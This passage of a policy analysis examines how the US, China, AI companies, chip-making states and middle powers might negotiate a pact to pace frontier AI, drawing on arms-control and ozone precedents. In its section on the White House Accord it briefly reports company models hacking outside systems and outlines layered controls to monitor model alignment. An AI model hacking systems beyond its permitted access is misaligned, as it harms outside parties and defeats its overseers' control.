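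**Sanctions** could reach other parts of the economy. The measures Scher and colleagues propose include economic sanctions and visa bans. Sanctions between economies as large as those of the US and China hurt both sides. In 2025, China responded to American trade measures by restricting exports of rare earths, which many manufacturers need. A government may therefore hesitate to impose heavy sanctions when it is only 81% sure.

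The choice also depends on who decides. Under the draft treaty, the US and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. They could probably agree to punish a third country. But if one of them was the suspect, the council would be deadlocked unless its rules excluded the accused from the vote, which neither is likely to accept. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by supporting each government's own efforts to verify compliance. Each government could then reach its own conclusion, though the two might disagree.

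**Threats of force** are the last resort. The draft treaty would have its members "disrupt" the development of superintelligence if necessary, which could mean anything from sabotage by hackers to an airstrike. Such a threat might stop a small state that had refused every inspection. Against the US or China, it would risk a nuclear war over a danger that might be smaller than the evidence suggested. Governments would be most tempted to strike hidden sites, but those are also the sites they would know least about. A steady power load, for example, isn't enough to tell a data centre from a large refrigerated warehouse.

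## Who would have to accept it, and what each would want

Sanctions and inspections would work only if the right governments and companies had accepted them first. Either the US or China could defeat an agreement alone by continuing to build frontier AI while the other held back. No other actor could do that at present, but several could greatly weaken an agreement, and most would want something in return for their support.

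| Actor | What its refusal would do | What it would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| China | Defeat the agreement | Equal terms, and fewer restrictions on the chips it can buy |
| United States | Defeat the agreement | Evidence that China is complying, and as much of its lead as it can keep |
| Frontier companies | Deprive governments of evidence and expertise, and delay new laws | Rules that bind every competitor, and legal permission to coordinate |
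| States in the chip supply chain | Let other countries build outside the agreement | Compensation for lost sales, and protection from retaliation |
| The EU, India, the Gulf states and other middle powers | Weaken the agreement's legitimacy, and give developers somewhere to move | A say in the rules, and secure access to AI |
| Developers of open-weight models | Spread capabilities to people outside the agreement | Freedom to publish models below a set level |

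### China's demand for equal terms

In his September essay, Amodei asked for a slower pace of AI development, eventually with China's cooperation. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Chinese officials and state media responded mostly to these proposed restrictions. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI development (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

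Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, complained that Amodei accepts the need to cooperate with China while advocating restrictions to slow it down, and the essay does both. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the US lead, and Anthropic maintains that democracies must lead in AI, so China would in effect be agreeing to stay behind. Since then, the US government has rejected the slowdown but tightened its chip controls. It may well have tightened them without Amodei's advice, but an official in Beijing would see that Washington had acted only on the request aimed at China.

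Beijing seems to object at least partly to the terms of restraint rather than to restraint itself. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Even the Global Times accepted in its editorial that AI could get out of control, and argued that excluding China would make this more likely.

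In Shenzhen, Xi said he wanted cooperation based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In an agreement on pace, fairness could mean limiting each country to the same percentage of its compute or to the same amount. Suppose the US has 900 units of AI compute and China has 100, which matches Parrack's nine-to-one estimate. If each country could use 5% of its compute for frontier research, the US would have 45 units for research and China 5. If each could use 5 units, they would have equal amounts, but the US could use less than 1% of its compute for research.

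American negotiators would want the percentage and Chinese negotiators would want the fixed cap. They could start with the percentage and lower the American share over several years. But in Gan's model, a halt is too expensive to monitor when the countries have equal compute, so an agreement might become harder to enforce as it brought China closer to parity.

China would also want a role in running the agreement. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for developing countries, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. A deal that left the rules to American agencies and evaluators would be hard for Beijing to present at home as anything but a defeat.

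### Whether pressure would help

Salib and Goldstein would use the threat of trade restrictions to overcome China's refusal to stay in second place. This differs from the existing chip controls because it is meant to get both countries to slow down. A threat might help if China would otherwise wait for the US to slow down first and then use the time to catch up.

The US would probably have to threaten China with more than cutting off chips. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China has placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China is "probably many years behind" in that effort. If Chinese companies are already doing without the H200, the threat of losing access to it won't put much pressure on them.

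A wider threat would expose the US to retaliation. In September 2026, the White House was still trying to get China's rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels" after the previous year's restrictions, according to the Associated Press. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Beijing would believe a threat to break the truce over AI only from a president who wanted AI to slow down, and Trump does not.

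Other critics think American pressure is the obstacle. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that US efforts to slow Chinese developers could cause a conflict and disrupt progress towards a global safety framework. Chip controls could also make an agreement harder to verify, because sales records reveal less as China makes more of its own chips.

On the other hand, the controls protect the lead that would allow the US to slow down, and they give it something valuable to offer. Both effects are probably real. But the US can bargain with the controls only if it is willing to give them up, and so far it has tightened them without saying what China could do to have them lifted.

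### The American government and its successors

Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears about the technology, The Straits Times reported. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Many in Washington share the concern about China behind his position. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that the Chinese Communist Party was mobilising vast national resources to catch up with and surpass the US. Anyone who believes this will want very strong evidence of Chinese compliance before accepting a pause.

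The administration does support some cooperation. Bessent has said the two countries should show how major powers can combine competition with responsible leadership, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump also changes course. He escalated a trade war with China in 2025 but was remarkably warm to Xi a year later. The title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) goes on to say not to count them out either, which seems about right.

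Some of his opponents want much more. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected that the ban would criminalise AI people already use. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

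The next Congress may be more receptive, because the Democrats won control of it in the November midterms. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party, had urged the two governments to use their September talks to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. But either ban would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto, so neither is likely to become law before his term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his mind.

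A treaty would be even harder to approve. The president has to submit it, and two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty banning nuclear tests, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier. Either party would need a good number of votes from the other to approve a treaty on AI.

A president could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement or by adopting a national policy in parallel with China's, but the next president could drop either one. China would have to consider this before shutting down research programmes that would take years to rebuild, and might ask for a commitment that outlasts an election. Congress could help by writing the limits into ordinary law, which needs only a majority in each house and the president's signature. A later Congress could still repeal that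 law, but this would take longer than it takes a president to drop a policy.

### What the public wants

The US government refuses to slow AI development, but in an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The result doesn't show that as many would accept a halt, pay for one, or trust China to keep its side of a deal. Someone may want AI to arrive more slowly at their own workplace and still want the US to stay ahead.

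Public opinion about AI differs widely between countries. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The question was about products, not the pace of development, and the Chinese sample was more urban, educated and connected than the general population. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, not including China, how they felt about AI in daily life. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

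Xi probably faces less public pressure to slow down than an American president does. He also doesn't face an election, so he could accept a slowdown even if most Chinese people disliked it. In the US, public concern could make an agreement possible if the president wanted one, but it hasn't led a president to want one.

### What the companies have offered

Governments would depend on frontier companies for most of their information about frontier AI. A company that opposed an agreement could withhold evidence, dispute every definition and lobby against the law that would put it into effect.

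In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, summarises the letter as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. The institute recommends using the US dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

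The employees asked for the ability to slow down AI development and left open whether to use it. This probably helped them get signatures, since someone who thinks a slowdown is premature can still want the tools to be ready.

Two months later, Amodei proposed to start using them, in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this at once and wants governments to require it of the others.
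2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
3. The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and verifiable.

The steps can overlap or happen in a different order. The second step shows most clearly what companies would want from governments. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. A company also has little reason to accept a limit that its competitors can ignore. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

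The heads of two rival companies endorsed the essay. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that Amodei was "right", and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said regulations and standards were "not at a place" to keep advancing AI. Neither reply committed a company to anything. But later that month Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

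### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

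1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking into systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, Basu reports, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

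None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance. A company with excellent controls could train its next model as soon as it had the chips. The accord could still have some effect on safety, and the board committee may be its most useful part. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that received such warnings directly could overrule the executives if its members were willing.

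The accord also shows what the companies will agree to under a president who opposes regulation. Amodei's first step and the accord's third layer both bring in outsiders, but an auditor who checks whether controls work may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. No Chinese developer signed, so the accord does not reassure American companies about their foreign competitors.

### Whether the leaders gain from setting the speed

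Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, believes Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for slowing it, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's sale of shares. According to Basu, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. In China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

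Karpf is particularly sceptical of the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned $80,000 would eventually apply for a job there, and might hesitate to criticise a future employer. If Anthropic's funders paid the evaluators properly, the evaluators would depend on the people they were meant to check. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and enforces this with heavy fines. Having a public agency pay evaluators from a levy on all frontier companies would deal with much of this problem. So would a rule barring evaluators from taking a job at the company for some years afterwards.

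Whether a limit on pace favours the leader depends on how it works. If every company has to cut its research by the same percentage, the ranking stays much as it was and the leader's position is more secure. A ceiling on capability holds back the leader first and lets the others catch up. Amodei's waiting period also restricts whoever has the best model most, since it applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would prefer the percentage cut, or expensive paperwork that small competitors couldn't afford.

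Karpf's charge is a fair warning, but it applies more strongly to some proposals than to others. His broader conclusion, that an industry shouldn't design its own regulation, holds even if Amodei's motives are good. Governments can use the companies' expertise and still set the limit themselves.

### The states that make the chips

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could each enforce an agreement by refusing to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside it, or undermine the agreement by selling to them. They would all lose business by enforcing it. China accounted for more than a third of the Dutch company ASML's sales in 2024. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, also run large factories in China, so South Korea would also risk Chinese retaliation.

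The Dutch government is the most openly supportive, since it led the September call for mandatory testing and a new international body. It also wants Europe to have its own frontier models and might ask for an agreement that allows them. Japan did not sign the call.

TSMC's cooperation would be essential, but China claims Taiwan as its territory and would not accept it as a party to a treaty. The US could get around this legal difficulty by using its own export rules, which already cover many foreign chips made with American technology. The political difficulty would be harder to get around. Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI and, in the same conversation, told him to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. If Beijing linked the two subjects, Taiwan's government would worry that Washington was trading the island's security for slower AI.

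This leverage would also end if China became able to make large numbers of advanced chips for itself and for export, because the other chip states could no longer decide who gets them.

### Middle powers

Middle powers are states that have no leading frontier developers but can influence AI through markets, supply chains or diplomacy. They can't slow the leaders directly, but they can offer developers a place to relocate or refuse to recognise rules that others wrote.

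The Gulf states matter most for relocation because they have cheap energy and money. In May 2025, the US and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. That capacity could power about five million H100s, which could perform 10²⁷ operations in less than five days at half their peak speed. The campus's chips come from American suppliers, so Washington would have considerable influence over their use. The Emirates would presumably want a guarantee that a limit on training wouldn't leave them with empty buildings.

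The EU has a large market, and its AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies offer there, wherever the models were trained. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. This gives companies a reason to comply unless they keep a model for internal research. Europe could therefore do more to enforce an agreement about products than one about training.

India and Brazil mainly want to depend less on foreign technology. Yao reports that India is collecting data in more than 22 of its languages and supporting a domestic developer, Sarvam AI. Brazil plans to invest about $4 billion over four years, and President Lula has repeatedly criticised large technology companies for monopolising AI. Both countries spend little compared with the leaders, so a cap at the frontier would hardly affect them at present. Their governments might still object to a rule that kept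 them from ever reaching the frontier.

Several middle-power officials are open to slowing down. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, the head of the OECD, Mathias Cormann, said that "occasionally we should slow down" and even pause to test and audit AI (Digital Watch, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026). Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI safety to aviation, where her country needed extensive tests to decide how far other aircraft should stay behind an A380. Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo wanted permanent institutions that could enforce standards in practice, not only on paper. Malaysia had led the creation of a safety network for south-east Asia in 2025.

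Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the same meeting that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries, and could make them accept limits if it understood the danger. He is right about population and economic power, but the rest of the world has rarely acted together on AI. None of the 21 governments that signed the Dutch call was a G7 member with a nuclear arsenal or a market the size of India's.

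### Developers of open-weight models

When someone publishes a model's weights, people who aren't bound by any agreement can use it. Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models, and their low cost helps China's diplomacy. Yao presents the supply of open models as a public good that turns AI from a resource for a few countries into a tool for many. In Malaysia, for example, one company runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips, and the national AI platform uses adapted models from Z.ai.

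Countries like Malaysia can keep using a model whose weights have been published even if relations with its developer turn bad, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model can cut off their access. They would therefore have reason to oppose a ban on publishing weights, even if they supported other limits.

Open-weight developers' interests vary. Z.ai has signed both the Seoul safety commitments and the Call for red lines, which suggests that at least one major developer would accept some limits. Companies that are behind publish weights to win customers from the leaders, so a ban on publishing them would take away one of their best ways to compete. They would probably want to publish freely any model that outside tests showed was below an agreed level of capability.

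That could work while only the largest models had dangerous capabilities. But the level would have to stay fixed even as closed models improved, because the danger from a published model depends on what it can do, not on how it compares with other models. Open-weight developers would therefore keep falling further behind if an agreement let the frontier advance, while under a halt they would at least know that the gap had stopped growing.

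### Whether a deal between the two would bring in the rest

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the US and China to attract nearly all other states. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would impose economic sanctions if stronger incentives were needed. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to join once they understand the risks better.

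Most states would probably find a loose limit easy to accept. A country with no frontier developer and no very large data centre already complies with a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The draft treaty would require more of them, because its 16-chip rule also affects universities.

The states that matter here are the ones with money, engineers and chips, and the US and China could put a lot of pressure on them. Suppose a country stayed out with 100,000 H100s and could buy no more. Training a model that takes 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods would occupy all of them for more than six years. If the compute needed for the same capability kept halving every eight months, the country could wait two years and then train an equivalent model in under ten months. But if the halt among the leaders slowed the discovery of better methods, so that halving took two years, training would still take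 more than three years after the wait.

A holdout would therefore take time to become a threat. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if only the US and China halted, the next closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The two governments could start without everyone else and use that time to recruit them.

The United States and China would find it easier to get other countries to comply with an agreement than to consent to it. The BRICS group, which includes China, India and Brazil, has declared that the UN should remain at the centre of AI governance. Yao rejects "a closed rule system defined by a small number of countries", a phrase that fits a pact between Washington and Beijing as well as it fits American policy. China would have to explain to the developing countries it has courted why two governments should decide for them. India has never joined the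 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considers the treaty's division of states discriminatory.

Amodei's preference for starting with democracies has a similar weakness. The Toda Peace Institute, which works on conflict prevention, argues that a closed group of states would struggle with both verification and legitimacy, and that the effects of a biological weapon or a loss of control would not stop at the group's borders. An early agreement among democracies could still produce standards and inspection methods for others to adopt, but the agreement would be less useful if Beijing saw it as proof that the real purpose was to contain China.

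The draft treaty allows more states to join its two-member Executive Council. Seats for the Netherlands and South Korea would help with chip controls, and one for India would make the council look less like a cartel. But Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes, because the thresholds may have to change quickly. Each government given a seat in return for its support could also delay the next revision.

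## What earlier agreements between rivals show

Rivals have agreed to restrain themselves before. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the limits between themselves, much as Scher and colleagues want the US and China to do now. Four cases are useful for comparison because they differ widely in how well governments could check compliance and in what members gained by joining.

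| Agreement | What it limited | Who had to join | How parties checked | What joining paid | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet missile treaties (1972 and 1987) | Launchers and missile defences, then a whole class of missile | Two governments | Satellites, and later inspectors too | Savings, and limits on the rival | For years, but all have ended |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons | Every state able to build them | Inspectors at declared nuclear sites | Civilian nuclear technology, and neighbours without the bomb | Mostly |
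| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological weapons | Every state able to make them | No inspections | The same promise from others | The Soviet Union broke it for well over a decade |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Gases that destroy the ozone layer | Every large producer and user | Reported data, and measurements of the air | Trade with members, and money for poorer states | Yes, despite some illegal production |

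### Why arms control is rare

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could have kept the same balance of power for less if they had agreed to cut spending. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such agreements are rare because inspectors see too much. A state can ease a rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors in, but the access that proves its compliance may also show the rival where to attack.

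In their model, one state could arm secretly while the other watches. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state keeps its promise if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λB* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other state detects one that hasn't succeeded yet. *S* is what the agreement saves the two states together, *B* is what a successful cheat gains compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of the programme. Suppose *S* is 4, *B* is 10 and *k* is 0.2. If *λ* is 20%, the chance of detection has to be at least 31%, and if *λ* is 40%, at least 92%. A technology that lets cheats succeed quickly needs much closer monitoring, which makes an agreement on AI harder.

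Monitoring must be close enough to deter cheating, but closer monitoring also reveals more secrets. If the closest monitoring that rivals can safely accept is still too weak to deter cheating, no agreement is possible. In the model, a deal is always possible without this security problem, however tempting it is to cheat.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that protected him. Saddam had reason to keep them out, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the US was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the US invaded in 2003. If China refused to let inspectors into a data centre on a military base, the US could easily make the same mistake.

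Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly to hide what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few weapons it had.

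Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, although the researchers chose them. A government that doesn't want a deal can also use secrecy as an excuse. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) examines why adversaries negotiate at all, which may be a more urgent question for AI than the technical problem. Trump has rejected a slowdown, but not because of what inspectors might see.

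### American and Soviet missiles

An American proposal in 1964 to freeze American and Soviet nuclear forces failed. Similar talks produced the first strategic arms agreements (SALT I) in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which by then could count missile silos without anyone's permission. Scher and Thiergart similarly expect better verification to encourage agreements on AI. The 1972 agreements also banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding missiles from them. Governments could adopt the same rule for large data centres at almost no cost.

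SALT I froze the number of launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to have a similar effect on AI developers.

From 1980, the US and the Soviet Union discussed smaller, mobile missiles that satellites couldn't follow. The US proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round, from 1985, the US asked for close access to only one production site, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their military's objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles.

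The missile sensor is the most encouraging precedent for AI verification. Engineers building a device that reports only whether a training run broke the limit would be trying to repeat what the sensor did. The precedent also suggests that governments should test claims that inspections would expose secrets before giving up on inspections.

The United States and the Soviet Union didn't need the same motives to agree on arms control. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued a mixture of them in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that both superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Washington and Beijing might likewise agree to prevent others from acquiring frontier AI while disagreeing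 about almost everything else.

As with missiles, only a few states lead in AI, and its largest facilities are visible from space. But the companies that built missiles worked for governments, which could stop ordering them. AI companies have investors and a worldwide market, so they don't depend on government orders in the same way.

The end of the INF Treaty shows how slow enforcement can be. The US publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile but did not withdraw until 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to confront violators because it wants to preserve the agreement. The five-year delay did limited harm when both countries had thousands of other warheads, but in Gan's model of an AI halt, the response window is never longer than 12 months.

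### Nuclear inspections

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own. Under the treaty, states without the bomb promised not to acquire it and accepted inspectors. In return they kept access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

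The inspectors mostly track nuclear material. Coe and Vaynman explain that this works better than looking for weapons because reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, while a team could turn the material into a bomb at any of many military bases. An AI agreement that tracked chips would follow the same logic, and its inspectors would watch an even narrower supply chain.

The comparison has serious limits, though. Inspectors treat 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that threshold is fairly stable, while the number of chips needed for a dangerous model might halve every eight months. The treaty also let the nuclear powers keep their weapons and restrained everyone else, whereas an agreement on the pace of frontier AI has to restrain the leaders in AI first.

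Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret nuclear programme, which inspectors missed because they visited only the sites that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, many states accepted wider inspections. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. Membership had given it time to learn. An AI agreement would carry the same risk if members could keep improving their methods and then withdraw.

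### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and soon expanded its programme under a civilian cover organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The first senior scientist to reveal the scale of the programme defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

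Tens of thousands of people worked in that programme, yet its scale stayed secret for more than 15 years. An AI agreement should therefore not rely on whistleblowers as its main protection against a secret project.

Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, until the US rejected the draft in 2001. The US argued that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger biodefence and commercial secrets. This is almost exactly the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. AI research shares the features that make biology hard to inspect: small teams can do important work, legitimate and forbidden projects look alike, and private companies own much of the knowledge.

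Biological weapons were easier to give up than frontier AI would be, in that they seemed less useful. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 partly because the US had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. No major government sees frontier AI that way. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a ban can survive a huge violation and still shape what states consider acceptable. But a rule against building superintelligence would need to be harder to violate, since one successful violation could defeat its purpose.

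### Making compliance pay

According to Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft*, most environmental treaties hardly change what states do. States usually follow their own interests, so a treaty has to change what is in their interest. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) says a treaty must get countries to join, get members to comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Meeting only one or two of these tests is easy. The UN's 1992 climate convention has nearly universal membership and perfect compliance because it requires no cuts in emissions. The New Delhi declaration on AI also has a good record because it doesn't require substantial changes in behaviour.

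The Kyoto Protocol required some cuts but couldn't enforce them. Canada was about 30 percentage points over its target in 2005. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in the first period was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next one. The penalty failed because it depended on the offending country's cooperation, and that country could avoid it by demanding a generous limit for the next period or by not joining.

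Barrett contrasts this with a dispute at the World Trade Organization. After the US imposed illegal steel tariffs, the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the EU acted. If one side broke an AI agreement, the other could also respond directly by resuming development, but unlike imposing tariffs, this would endanger the side responding.

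The Montreal Protocol passes all three tests. It limits consumption as well as production, so a member gains little by moving factories abroad. It banned trade in the controlled gases with countries outside the treaty, and the threat of this ban was enough to make them join. Richer members had paid poorer ones $2.27 billion by July 2007 for the cost of complying. Developing countries got more time but had to reach the same end point.

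Each of these has an AI equivalent. Members could refuse to sell chips to non-members, pay for safe AI services in poorer countries, and count the compute that a company rents abroad towards its home country's limit. Barrett also notes an early plan to restrict goods made *using* the gases, which experts found impractical. AI would have the same problem, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but can't tell whether a drug or a car was designed with a prohibited model.

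Two advantages of the ozone treaty are much harder to reproduce in an AI agreement. The companies that made the harmful gases were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the one it closed. A company told to stop at today's AI capabilities has no equally profitable substitute, although it could sell specialised tools and existing models. Scientists can also detect banned gases by sampling the air, but they cannot detect secret AI training that way. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, and others later traced much of it to eastern China, where production then fell.

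Barrett more broadly advises splitting a large problem into separate agreements, each with its own means of enforcement. For AI, that would mean letting a deal on biological weapons go ahead before governments had agreed on compute. He is also pessimistic about conditional offers. Europe repeatedly promised deeper emission cuts if other rich countries matched them, and the others declined. Anthropic's promise to slow down if its rivals do so verifiably could meet the same response.

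### Which features AI shares

| Feature | Missile treaties | Nuclear spread | Biological weapons | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few leading actors | Two states | Five nuclear powers at first, but many capable states | A few large programmes | A small group of producers | Two states and a few companies |
| Visible facilities | Silos, but not mobile missiles | Most reactors and enrichment plants | Hardly any | Factories, and traces in the air | Large data centres, but not small sites or research |
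| Civilian value | Little | High | High for biology, none for the weapons | High | Very high |
| Speed of change | Years | Years | Years | Years | Months |
| Private ownership | Contractors to the state | Mixed | Mixed | Mostly private | Mostly private |
| Substitutes | Other weapons | Inspected civilian reactors | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | Other chemicals | Only partial |

The missile treaties look closest to frontier AI in who has to agree, and biology looks closest in what inspectors would have to find. AI's civilian value is the greatest difficulty in the table, because governments in the other cases could usually give up what was dangerous and keep most of what their citizens wanted.

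### Years of talks and months of progress

Diplomats negotiating earlier agreements rarely had to worry that their subject would change completely before they finished. In April 2026, the experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected the length of the longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months. If that rate continued, task length would grow as follows during negotiations as long as the historical ones.

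| Agreement | Main talks | Length in months | Growth in AI task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | November 1969 to May 1972 | 30 | 20-fold |
| INF Treaty, second round | March 1985 to December 1987 | 33 | 26-fold |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 to July 1968 | 35 | 32-fold |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 to April 1972 | 44 | 78-fold |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 to September 1987 | 9 | 2.4-fold |

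The experts' rate may be too slow. Anthropic's figures for its own models imply a doubling about every three months. At that rate, task length would grow sevenfold even during talks as short as Montreal's. The table also understates how long the agreements took, because it leaves out years of preparation and failed attempts.

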